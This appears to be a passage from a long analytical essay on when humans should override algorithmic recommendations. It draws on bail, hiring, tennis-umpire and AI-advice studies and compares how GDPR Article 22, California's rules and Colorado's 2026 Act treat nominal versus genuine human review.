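Someone judging an override without knowing its result can still consider how such overrides usually turn out. If most do harm, it is reasonable to give little credit for overriding itself. The bail study by Angelova and colleagues, published as a working paper in 2023 and in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, supports this view. It covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

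Judges may depart from a tool's recommendations simply because they are stricter or more lenient, even if they agree with its ranking of defendants. To separate skill from strictness, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate:

D = M(judge) − M(tool)

M is the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again before their case ends. If a judge releases 80 per cent of defendants, M(tool) is what that share would have been if the judge had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. The researchers estimated M(tool) from the releases of more lenient judges. A positive D means that the judge chose whom to release less well than the tool would have.

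The judges rejected 12 per cent of the tool's recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain. On average, D was 2.4 percentage points, a 15 per cent increase in misconduct. Angelova and colleagues found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the tool and that nearly 70 per cent would have done better by tossing a coin. The results were similar when the researchers weighted different kinds of misconduct by their cost to society, so judges were not simply accepting more missed hearings to prevent serious crimes.

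In a survey, the 10 per cent of judges who beat the tool gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the tool did not use, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The two groups did not differ in years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

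A court that wanted to credit the judges who beat the tool would have trouble identifying them. Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges did so, but their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show reliably which ones. A judge who beat the tool over a few hundred cases may have been skilled or just lucky.

Hiring managers did badly too. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015, revised 2017), Hoffman, Kahn and Li examined 15 firms that hired people for routine service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online questionnaire rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they preferred. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant over a higher-rated one.

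Turnover was these firms' main problem, since half of the employees who left did so within 99 days. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, with each standard deviation increase in the rate of exceptions linked to 6 to 7 per cent less time in the job. Among applicants who were passed over but joined in a later month, greens stayed roughly 14 per cent longer, and yellows roughly 12 per cent longer, than the reds hired ahead of them. In the firms that recorded output, the exceptions did not seem to bring in faster workers either.

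Hoffman and colleagues had no data on job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been hires made after a better-rated applicant turned the job down. The result held when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where such refusals are less likely to explain an exception.

Most people did not beat these tools, even though both were simple and are now old. The bail tool adds up points for things like age and criminal record and shows judges two scores from 1 to 6, while the job test reduces a questionnaire to a colour. The bail scores predicted misconduct about as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model, so that model may not have been much harder to beat. Newer AI could still be harder to beat because it can read the notes and free text that used to give a good judge an advantage.

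The Allegheny staff probably did better than most of the judges and managers because their tool used false data and they had access to the correct information. Operators appear to override well when they know a relevant fact that the machine lacks, and badly when they reinterpret facts it has already taken into account. Petrov knew such a fact, which was that the radar screens were empty. An operator who can name one has a stronger claim to credit than someone who only had a feeling about the case.

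### Overriding newer AI

Recent experiments have an advantage over the bail and hiring studies because the researchers know the right answer to every task. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI that combined several kinds of data gave participants advice that was correct 75 per cent of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5 per cent of trials. Most of these overrides were mistakes, since the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those cases. Participants still did slightly better than chance, as 32 per cent of their overrides rejected wrong advice, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random overrides.

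Changing how the AI presented its advice made participants more likely to follow it, but no better at telling good advice from bad. With one interface, they followed 68 per cent of the correct advice and rejected 44 per cent of the incorrect advice. With another, they followed 77 per cent of the correct advice but rejected only 35 per cent of the incorrect advice.

How often an override is right also depends on how often the AI is wrong:

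share of overrides that are right = (e × w) / (e × w + (1 − e) × r)

Here e is the share of advice that is wrong, w the share of wrong advice that people override, and r the share of correct advice that they override. In the November experiment e was 25 per cent, w about 39 per cent and r about 28 per cent, which gives the 32 per cent above. If e fell to 5 per cent and people behaved the same way, only 7 per cent of their overrides would be right. People would probably override a more accurate AI less often, but unless they also got better at telling wrong advice from correct advice, a larger share of their overrides would be mistakes. A low success rate can still be acceptable where a missed error would be catastrophic and a needless override would do little harm, as with a missile warning that other officers can check.

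Chen (2025), in *The Paradox of Expertise, AI-Reliance, and Performance in Educational Tutoring Decision-Making Tasks*, found a similar loss with GPT-4, a 2023 model that much stronger ones have since replaced. Ninety-five experienced tutors and other participants judged whether tutors had praised students correctly. People who had the AI's help were more accurate than those who didn't, but less accurate than the AI alone, so they lost more correct answers than they gained by disagreeing with it.

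People also fail to override when they should. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 Greek teachers, who were more likely to let an unfairly harsh grade stand if they thought an AI, rather than another teacher, had given it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians treated simulated patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a treatment. Most physicians kept relying on the classification although the patients' recoveries showed it was wrong, even in an experiment where the treatment worked for no one. Giving operators information that the machine lacks may therefore not be enough to make them use it.

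General distrust of AI may help some people notice its errors. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. Those sceptical of AI caught more of its mistakes and were more accurate, while those who liked automation relied on it too much. The hiring managers who most often rejected a test's ratings chose worse employees, but sceptics did better at this task, where they could check each suggestion against the material in front of them.

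## How the fear of blame changes decisions

Participants in blame experiments know that the decision ended badly, but a judge deciding on bail doesn't yet know the outcome and has to guess which mistake would bring the most trouble. If judges act on that guess, an algorithm's recommendation can change their decisions by changing the guess, even if it gives them no new information about the defendant.

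### What each mistake costs the judge

In the model that Albright developed, a judge chooses between harsh bail (demanding money or ordering detention) and lenient bail (release without payment). The judge cares only about damage to reputation. One cost, c(detention), arises whenever a defendant stays in jail. Another, c(misconduct), arises whenever someone released without payment misses court or is arrested again. A defendant who pays money bail and then offends costs the judge nothing. The judge therefore sets harsh bail when

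c(detention) / c(misconduct) < Pr(misconduct if released) / Pr(detention if harsh)

Suppose that harsh bail always leads to detention, so that the last probability is 1. Suppose also that a detention costs the judge 1 unit of criticism and a release that goes wrong costs 5. The judge then releases anyone whose risk of misconduct is below one in five. A recommendation changes the 5. Advice to release lets the judge share the blame, while a judge who releases someone against advice to detain has to explain an ignored warning. (All the costs are invented.)

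| The tool's advice | Cost of a detention | Cost of a release that goes wrong | The judge releases anyone with a risk below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Release | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| Detain | 1 | 8 | 12.5% |

If a judge privately puts a defendant's risk at 25 per cent, the judge jails the defendant when there is no advice and releases them when the tool recommends release. At 15 per cent, the judge releases the defendant unless the tool recommends detention. The recommendation changes the decision without changing the judge's estimate of the risk.

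Judges become harsher still when some defendants can afford money bail. If only half of defendants fail to pay, the threshold without advice drops from 20 to 10 per cent, because setting bail always protects the judge, who bears the burden of a detention only half the time.

Judges in many courts release most defendants, which the model, taken literally, doesn't explain. Esthappan's interviews suggest that judges face almost no public criticism for needless detention, so the model's threshold for detention should be almost zero and nearly everyone should be in jail. Judges must also care about the law, crowded jails or the defendants themselves. The model can include these as reasons to avoid detention, but then its reasons to avoid misconduct should include concern for victims, which no recommendation reduces.

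### Kentucky adds advice to a score

Kentucky offered an unusual test because its judges had access to predictions before they received recommendations. A pretrial officer answered twelve yes-or-no questions about each defendant, such as whether they had a settled address or earlier convictions, and added up the points for a score between 0 and 24. The officer then phoned a judge and could describe the defendant as low risk (0 to 5 points), moderate risk (6 to 13) or high risk (14 or more).

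In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for other defendants, and the risk scoring did not change. If a recommendation matters only because it conveys risk, judges who already knew the risk level should have made the same decisions as before. If it reduces the consequences for a judge when a release goes badly, lenient bail should have become more common, but only for defendants at low or moderate risk.

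The legislature wanted judges to grant lenient bail much more often. About 90 per cent of cases fell into those two groups, and judges had been granting lenient bail in less than a third of them. To match existing practice, the state would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4, instead of below 14. Albright told McKay that after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

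Albright examined about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, leaving out offences for which the same law required police to stop making arrests. The first method, *difference-in-differences*, compares how two groups changed over the same period. The rate of lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent, relative to the trend for high-risk defendants. If judges had become more lenient in general, the rate would have risen for both groups. Albright found no sign that the groups were diverging before the law, although the pre-law records cover less than three months because Kentucky had revised its scoring in March 2011.

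The second method compares defendants on either side of the cut-off. Someone with 13 points is almost as risky as someone with 14, but judges were advised to release only the first. After the law, judges granted lenient bail 12.7 percentage points more often just below the line than just above it. Part of that gap arose because judges were told the risk was "moderate" instead of "high", and because fewer of the people below the line had felony convictions. Both differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation, compared with a lenient bail rate of 16 per cent for defendants with 14 points.

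That figure could still be too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which officers could previously leave out of the call. Some judges may have been reacting to hearing the level for the first time, not to the recommendation. To estimate how often judges had already used the level, Albright compared cases on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the advice does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which implies that judges had already used the level in about 80 per cent of cases (7.9 divided by 9.9). Allowing for the remaining 20 per cent puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40 per cent in lenient bail for these borderline cases. The range reflects only this correction, not sampling error.

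Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Any judge could tell that they were low risk, so telling judges the risk level should have made little difference. The share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

The law freed fewer people from jail than these figures suggest. The American Constitution Society (2018), a progressive legal organisation, reported that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who were actually released rose from 63 to 67 per cent. If judges had always followed the recommendations, it would have risen by 37 points. The samples may differ, but a likely reason the rise was smaller than the earlier figures suggest is that many people whom judges now excused from paying would have found the money anyway.

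### Cover, habit or obedience

The Kentucky results are strong evidence that recommendations do more than convey risk, but weaker evidence that fear of blame is the reason. Albright's wording has become more cautious. In a draft circulated in March 2024, Albright put the effect on borderline cases at 50 per cent and described the results as consistent with "reputational cover". Albright's newest abstract keeps the corrected figure of 30 to 40 per cent but refers only to recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", a phrase that includes blame but is not limited to it.

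A judge might start from the state's recommendation and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Evidence from older sentencing guidelines seems consistent with this. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl in which officials had miscalculated some recommended sentences, and the errors affected the sentences that judges imposed. But judges could also have followed a miscalculated recommendation because citing it would protect them from blame, so the study doesn't separate anchoring from fear of blame.

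Following advice also saves effort. Kentucky judges had to give a reason only when they rejected it. A few words were enough, so accepting the advice saved little effort, but a default can still be convenient on a call lasting a few minutes.

Legal duty is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Judges may have followed the "recommendation" simply because it was part of a statute. According to Justia's *Pretrial release and bail options*, a court "shall order" a low-risk defendant's release on a promise to appear or on an unsecured bond, which requires no payment in advance. Under a later text on FindLaw, the court also "shall release" moderate-risk defendants on the same terms. Albright quotes a report that judges in New York City routinely said they released people only because the law forced them to. She treats this as evidence of cover from blame, but the judges may equally have been describing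 the law accurately.

Yet Kentucky's judges acted as though they still had a choice. Even after a 15-point rise, they set harsh bail for more than half of the low- and moderate-risk defendants. Esthappan cites 2018 research by Megan Stevenson, which found that Kentucky judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply, then fell just as sharply when administrators' support for the tool faded. Pressure from within the court system explains that decline better than legal duty or protection from public blame, since judges could still cite the statute. Judges may have feared blame from administrators, which is different from the fear of blame in the model.

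The misdemeanour cases with no risk factors also fit the model less well than they first appear to. Cover from blame should matter most for borderline defendants, like the one at 25 per cent in the example. A judge who demands money from someone with no record and a minor charge is probably following a routine, and a new instruction from the state can break that routine whether or not the judge fears a scandal. The result still fits the model if some judges fear a bad release so much that even these defendants seem too risky.

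Evidence from other settings is also limited. Albright describes a study by David Hausman of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which detains people facing deportation. Release rates halved after the agency removed release recommendations from its risk tool, but the risk predictions changed at the same time, so the removal may not explain the whole drop.

### Judges before an election

A scandal hurts a judge more just before an election, while the effects of anchoring, effort and legal duty should not vary much with the electoral calendar. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) uses competitive partisan elections to test whether public scrutiny changes how judges use a bail algorithm. The data cover 38,953 hearings before 55 judges from November 2016 to July 2019. Seventeen of the judges faced re-election in 2017, and the other 38 were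 the comparison group.

The two groups handled very similar cases. In each group, the algorithm recommended detention in 20 per cent of hearings, and 43 per cent of defendants faced a felony charge. Over the whole period, judges released 67 per cent of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining. Just before the election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain, but they returned to normal soon afterwards.

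The model predicts this if an election increases the penalty for visible misconduct. In the worked example, doubling the penalty for defying advice to detain from 8 to 16 would lower the release threshold from 12.5 to about 6 per cent. The timing makes this better evidence of fear of blame than anything from Kentucky. But it doesn't show that judges feared defying the algorithm itself. The defendants it recommended detaining were also the riskiest, and an election opponent could attack a judge for releasing them whether or not a tool had flagged them. The study also covers only 17 judges and one election year.

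The extra caution brought little visible benefit, as misconduct rates barely changed. Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of scrutiny will not make judges use algorithms more effectively. But the data may be too coarse to detect a small benefit. If judges had detained ten more of every hundred defendants the tool recommended detaining, they would have detained only two more of every hundred defendants overall.

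Fear of blame can also lead judges to reject an algorithm's advice. In an earlier bail study by the same researchers, some judges jailed more low-risk defendants after a released defendant was arrested for a violent crime. Albright suggests this could be because the judges then had more to lose from a mistake. If so, they did not think that citing the algorithm's advice to release would protect them enough.

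### Umpires whom a machine can correct

Professional tennis, unlike bail, lets researchers count both kinds of mistake. The camera system Hawk-Eye records where each ball lands, with an average error of 3.6 mm. Since 2006 players have been able to challenge an umpire's call and have the replay shown on a stadium screen. Hawk-Eye had recorded some tournaments before then, so *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) could compare umpires' original calls in 109 matches where players could not challenge and 589 where they could. Umpires never saw Hawk-Eye's result before making a call, but in matches with challenges they knew it might be used to correct them publicly.

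The umpires began calling more close balls in. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points from about 25 per cent. For balls up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 percentage points.

Almog and colleagues explain this by what happens after a correction. When Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call during a rally, the point is over and the outcome is clear. A wrong "out" call has already stopped the rally, so the chair umpire has to judge whether the player could have returned the ball. The umpire then awards the point or orders a replay, which gives the players a second decision to argue about.

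Correction rates support this explanation. Among mistakes within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 34 per cent of wrong "in" calls but only 22 per cent of wrong "out" calls. Umpires shifted towards wrong "in" calls even though players were more likely to expose them. They seem to have cared more about how awkward a correction would be than about how likely it was. Bail judges in Albright's model likewise respond to how much a mistake would harm them, and not only to how likely it is.

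Umpires also adjusted their calls within matches. After Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call later close balls in than after it upheld one. Overturned "in" calls had the opposite effect, but it was smaller (6.7 percentage points) and the evidence for it was weaker.

An earlier version of the research reported that umpires had become more accurate overall, and Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024) gave the fall in mistakes as 8 per cent. The current version estimates a fall of 1.1 percentage points for balls within 100 mm of the line, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On serves landing within 20 mm, the mistake rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. The results show no clear general improvement, but also no sign that umpires grew careless because a machine would catch their errors.

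Tournaments did not adopt the system at random. When the researchers compared only events observed both with and without challenges, the shift was about 30 per cent smaller and no longer statistically significant, partly because the sample was much smaller. A senior official told them that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in. Umpires might also have learned from the replays where they tended to go wrong, or felt embarrassed in front of a crowd, and the study cannot separate these reasons. Almog and colleagues report that research on a challenge system Major League Baseball introduced in 2026 found a similar effect. Umpires there changed their threshold for calls when one side's challenges put more pressure on them.

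The shift matters to a system owner deciding whether to pay for this kind of review. If umpires had kept making their old mistakes, Hawk-Eye's correction rates would have left 10.2 errors in every 100 calls within 100 mm of the line. With the calls they actually made, the figure was 9.0. If all errors count equally, review was worth more than an engineer would have predicted from the old mistakes. But if a wrong "in" call did more than about four times the harm of a wrong "out" call, review was worth less than predicted, because umpires had shifted towards wrong "in" calls. David Almog told Kellogg Insight that judges might release fewer people if an algorithm could overrule their releases.

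### Whether the protection is real

In Albright's interpretation, judges in Kentucky acted as if an algorithm's recommendation would protect them from blame. But following the algorithm did not reduce blame in any of the three samples that Ozer and colleagues surveyed. If fear of blame does explain the Kentucky results, the judges either overestimated their protection or were worried about critics unlike the people surveyed.

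Judges could easily overestimate how much an algorithm's recommendation protects them from blame. Few releases end in a killing that reaches the newspapers, so a judge may never have to test the excuse of having followed the recommendation. Colleagues' experience doesn't help much, because a judge who followed a recommendation and escaped criticism might have escaped it anyway.

The people whose opinions matter to a judge may also differ from survey respondents. Legislators, election opponents and court administrators decide whether a judge keeps the job, and nobody has tested whether they accept "I followed the recommendation" as a defence. All participants in the drunk-driving experiments had also just read about the dead pedestrian. In real life, someone first has to turn a bad outcome into a story, and an ignored warning makes a better story than a judge who did what the tool advised.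 Following a recommendation could therefore make a judge less likely to be attacked, even if it didn't soften the attack. Albright quotes a school therapist who felt this pressure ("you're just going to let them go?") when software rated someone high risk.

Some of the protection may come from feeling less responsible, apart from how others assign blame. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash. Judges who receive a recommendation can always decide against it, so they may not feel the same relief, but even slight relief could affect their behaviour without changing how others judge them. Albright's model would not capture this effect because it includes only reputation.

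Some judges apparently follow advice from risk assessment tools they don't regularly agree with. Esthappan cites a national survey in which 63 per cent of judges said they always or often agreed with risk scores, while 79 per cent said they always or often decided in line with the tool's recommendations, though the two questions were not quite the same. In Esthappan's own interviews, judges cited scores selectively, often to justify harsher conditions. Judges who can choose when to mention a score can use it to protect themselves from blame for a decision they had already made, even though the score may not have influenced it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of research on judges notes that they vary widely in how closely they follow recommendations and are inconsistent across types of defendant.

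Concern for reputation can even make people avoid an algorithm's help. Almog and colleagues cite two experiments that David Almog reported in 2025. In one, people disregarded an AI's recommendations because they were concerned about how they would look, even though other people's opinions had no effect on their pay. In the other, workers used AI less, and performed worse, when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. These workers seem to expect that following an AI will make them look less capable, a view similar to that of the survey participants who thought a judge should have relied on personal judgement.

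Neither Albright nor Ozer and colleagues asked judges how much blame they expected. Researchers could give judges the drunk-driving scenario, ask them to predict the public's blame ratings for each version, and compare these with the ratings Ozer and colleagues collected. If judges predicted much less blame for following the algorithm, they would be expecting protection from blame that the public does not give. If they predicted no difference, fear of public blame would be a poor explanation for what happened in Kentucky.

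## Laws that treat a decision differently once a human takes part

The public may still blame a judge who follows an algorithm's recommendation, but an organisation can sometimes avoid legal duties by involving a person in its algorithm's decisions. Some laws on automated decisions apply only when no human takes part, so system owners can affect which laws they must follow by deciding whether a person has to approve each case.

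Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that this amounts to a ban, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can demand human intervention, give their side, contest the result and ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

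These rules depend on the word "solely", which Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* describes as a long-standing concern. If a bank's software refuses loans by itself, the bank needs one of the three justifications and must let applicants ask for human review. If an employee considers each refusal first, Article 22 does not apply, and applicants lose its right to human review. Even a brief look at the file can have this effect.

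### A credit score that counted as the decision

The 2023 case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay. The court calls her OQ. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to say which factors it used or how it weighted them. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner sided with SCHUFA, and OQ went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the court in Luxembourg.

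If the lender had been the only one to make a decision, nobody would have had to explain it properly. SCHUFA would have had no duty to reveal its logic because it had decided nothing, and the lender generally could not reveal a logic it did not know. The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as the decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The effect on applicants was significant because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was low. Producing such a score is therefore unlawful unless one of the three justifications applies.

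Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that the bank's employees made no difference because they nearly always followed the score. That is right about SCHUFA's position, but the judgment leaves the bank's position open. The court did not have to decide whether a refusal counts as a human decision when the employee who confirms it confirms nearly all of them, because it had found an earlier step that involved no human.

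In the New Jersey bail case, an American district court had reached almost the opposite result about a score's maker. It thought the judge's freedom to reject the risk score made it hard to blame the tool for a killing. SCHUFA's customers were also free to reject its scores, but they hardly ever did, and the European court looked at how they acted in practice. The comparison has limits, since the New Jersey mother wanted damages for a death and OQ wanted information about her own data.

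The ruling also may not apply to every scoring company. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, points out that the court treated the score as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behaved. Another company could try to show that its customers behave differently, but the court did not say how differently they would have to behave. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County investigated 66 per cent of the calls their tool labelled mandatory, well short of "almost all". If a bank followed a score at that rate, the score might fall outside Article 22.

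A test based on how often people follow the algorithm also gives system owners an incentive to override it more often. A bank could weaken the case against its scoring company by approving more applicants with low scores, and the law would not consider whether its employees chose those applicants well. If they chose as badly as most of the judges and hiring managers described earlier, more loans would go unpaid even though the bank's legal position had improved.

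### California's test of what the reviewer does

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without *human involvement*. A reviewer counts as involved only if they

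- know how to interpret and use the output,
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information, and
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Suppose that a lender's software recommends refusing a loan, and an employee who has forty seconds for each file clicks "confirm". The employee has been trained and can change the result, so the case turns on whether forty seconds is enough to review and analyse the relevant information. If it is not, the lender is in the same position as one that employs no reviewer. It has to tell applicants beforehand that it uses the system, and explain afterwards how the system produced its output. It also has to let them either opt out in favour of another process or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. (Some tests of ability used for hiring and admissions are exempt from this last duty.)

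The regulations appear to anticipate employees who take part in a decision, but not enough to exempt the system from the rules. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the notice must explain the human's role, even though the rules would not have covered the system if a fully qualified human had taken part.

California's test depends on the review process, not on how often the reviewer agrees with the software. An employee who studies every file and confirms every refusal meets the test, while the same record at a lender that buys SCHUFA's scores would help to show that the score was the real decision. California's approach is fairer to a reviewer whose software is usually right. It is also easier to satisfy on paper, because a lender can document the reviewer's training and authority, but only the reviewer knows how carefully they analyzed each file.

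The rules apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law, such as those with annual revenue above roughly $28 million or those that handle the data of at least 100,000 people or households. A small landlord may therefore be able to automate every refusal without having any duty to applicants under these rules.

### Colorado's test of whether the output mattered

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, but not bail hearings. It exempts most health-care providers in the state from its notice and review duties, except as employers. It also exempts medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration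 oversees from those duties. These exemptions leave out many of the doctors and tools in the malpractice experiments.

The new law's start date is not quite certain. The AI company xAI sued over the earlier law in April, and Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the case could delay the new law. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the compliance date.

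The Colorado Act can cover a decision even when a human takes part. It applies whenever an algorithm *materially influences* a decision, which requires its output to be more than a trivial factor and to affect the outcome. Scoring or ranking applicants can be enough, even if a person decides afterwards. The employee with forty seconds per file would therefore make little difference to the lender's duties. Within thirty days of refusing the loan, the lender would have to explain in plain language what part the algorithm played. The applicant could then seek to correct wrong data, though not the score itself, and ask for *meaningful human review* "to the extent commercially reasonable".

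The definition of that review requires most of what a nominal reviewer lacks. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, and consider the available primary evidence. They must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind it, and they must not "default to the system output". The definition omits only a requirement for enough time, although a reviewer with no time could hardly consider the evidence.

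Neither an organisation nor an applicant can easily prove whether an employee defaulted to an algorithm's output. The attorney general may write rules on when to infer that the algorithm influenced a decision, and a draft published in October tried to do so. According to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the draft presumes influence if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the result. An organisation can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information.

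Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who agrees with the software for good reasons of their own falls under the presumption, so the better the software and the reviewer are, the more often it applies. Some invented numbers show how strong the objection is. Say that the software is right about 95 per cent of loans and a careful employee, working alone, is right about 90 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right in 85.5 per cent of cases and both are wrong in 0.5 per cent:

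0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

The employee and the software would agree on 86 per cent of loans even if the employee had never seen the software's answers, so agreement is weak evidence that one influenced the other.

Crenshaw's further argument, that the presumption removes the incentive to have humans review cases at all, goes too far, because an organisation can rebut the presumption with a record of real review. Employees who only click "confirm" don't produce such a record. The rule mainly makes undocumented review less valuable. A reviewer who wrote down a view of the case before seeing the software's answer would have good evidence of real review, much like a radiologist who reads the scan first.

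The presumption also protects applicants better when the software and the employee both reject them than when the employee overrides a recommendation to approve. If the software recommends approving a loan and the employee refuses it, the output and the result do not match, so the presumption does not apply. The applicant may then have no right to a notice or a second look, even though the employee may have made the worse mistake.

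CCIA, the computer industry's lobby, wanted a rule closer to the opposite presumption. Its *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026) proposed that general-purpose AI tools should not trigger the Act where a human "retains full decision authority". But authority is the easiest of the conditions to grant on paper. The lender in the example could give it to every employee without adding any time to the forty seconds.

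Crenshaw also wants the state to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria chosen by people, such as an income threshold for a flat. The argument is that these tools have no discretion of their own because a human set the rule. But that human is a system owner who has never seen the applicant. The exclusion would count choosing a threshold as human decision-making. By the same reasoning, a state that releases every defendant below a set score could say that its legislators had decided.

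### Review after the applicant complains

A person who reviews a refusal after a complaint does a different job from one who initially approves it. The complaint can contain facts that the software never had, for example that a debt belonged to someone else.

In August, Colorado issued a draft intended to keep the second reviewer from simply repeating the first decision. According to Seyfarth, an American law firm, the reviewer would have to be independent of the original decision-maker where feasible, could not be that person's subordinate, and would have to be able to carry out the review without the algorithm's help. Independence matters because few people want to find fault with their manager's decision. Working without the algorithm is a more doubtful requirement. It prevents the reviewer from deferring to the software, but it also removes a source of information that, in the bail data,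 was better than most judges.

Crenshaw argues that the October version is too prescriptive because the statute requires only a trained individual with authority to override. But the statute's definition also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), as drafted in August, would also require refusal notices to describe the part that people played in the decision. In one example, a job applicant's automated score counted equally with the scores given by the employees who interviewed them. In another, software set a tenant's deposit and "an employee" checked it. Neither example names the employees. A named reviewer would probably take more care, but might also be blamed for a system they had not chosen. The Colorado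 Attorney General must adopt final rules before 1 January.

### Who answers for the mistake

The three laws differ most in how they treat a nominal reviewer.

| Law | No human | Nominal reviewer | Genuine reviewer makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation needs a justification and must offer human intervention | A supplier of scores is bound if its customers nearly always follow them; the customer's own position is unsettled | Article 22 does not apply, but the organisation still answers for using data fairly and accurately |
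| California's regulations | The business owes notice, access, and usually an opt-out or an appeal | The same as with no human | The regulations do not apply, and the person has to rely on other laws |
| Colorado's 2026 Act | The organisation owes an explanation and, where reasonable, a human review | The same, and a review that is only nominal breaches the Act | The same duties apply if the output affected the result |

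None of these provisions puts a duty or a penalty on the individual reviewer. The GDPR holds the *controller* responsible, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data. California's regulations bind businesses. In Colorado, if a decision breaks the state's discrimination laws, the court divides fault between the deployer, which used the algorithm, and the developer, which supplied it. The developer pays only if the deployer used the tool as intended and the tool materially influenced the decision. A one-person business can still be liable. For example, a landlord who screens tenants with an app is both a system owner and an operator.

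The automated-decision laws put the legal risk on the organisation that designed the process, which weakens Elish's worry about moral crumple zones. But they do not stop an employer from disciplining the employee who clicked "confirm", and they cannot change the public's habit of blaming the human more. North Carolina's bail law, by contrast, puts the magistrate's job at risk rather than the legislators'.

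The Colorado General Assembly provided that using an algorithm "does not excuse, justify, or provide a defense to" any legal obligation, so a lender that discriminates cannot defend itself by saying that the software recommended it. The Act also voids contract terms under which a developer or deployer shifts liability for its own discrimination to the other, although either may buy insurance. Without that rule, a large developer could make small customers promise to pay for the developer's mistakes.

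Colorado's enforcement looks much weaker than its definitions. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties to notify and review. Applicants cannot sue under the Act, although they keep their rights under other laws. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give an organisation sixty days to fix a violation before taking action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. The legislature gave the office $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need an extra two-fifths of a full-time employee. An organisation that relies on nominal reviewers may therefore run little risk of anyone finding out.

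### Whether requiring a human helps

The main argument for requiring a human is that someone must be able to notice what the software cannot, as the staff in Allegheny County apparently did. Applicants can also argue with a human. Dropping the requirement would not make organisations test their algorithms any better, and it would remove one of the few ways a refused applicant can present a fact missing from the data.

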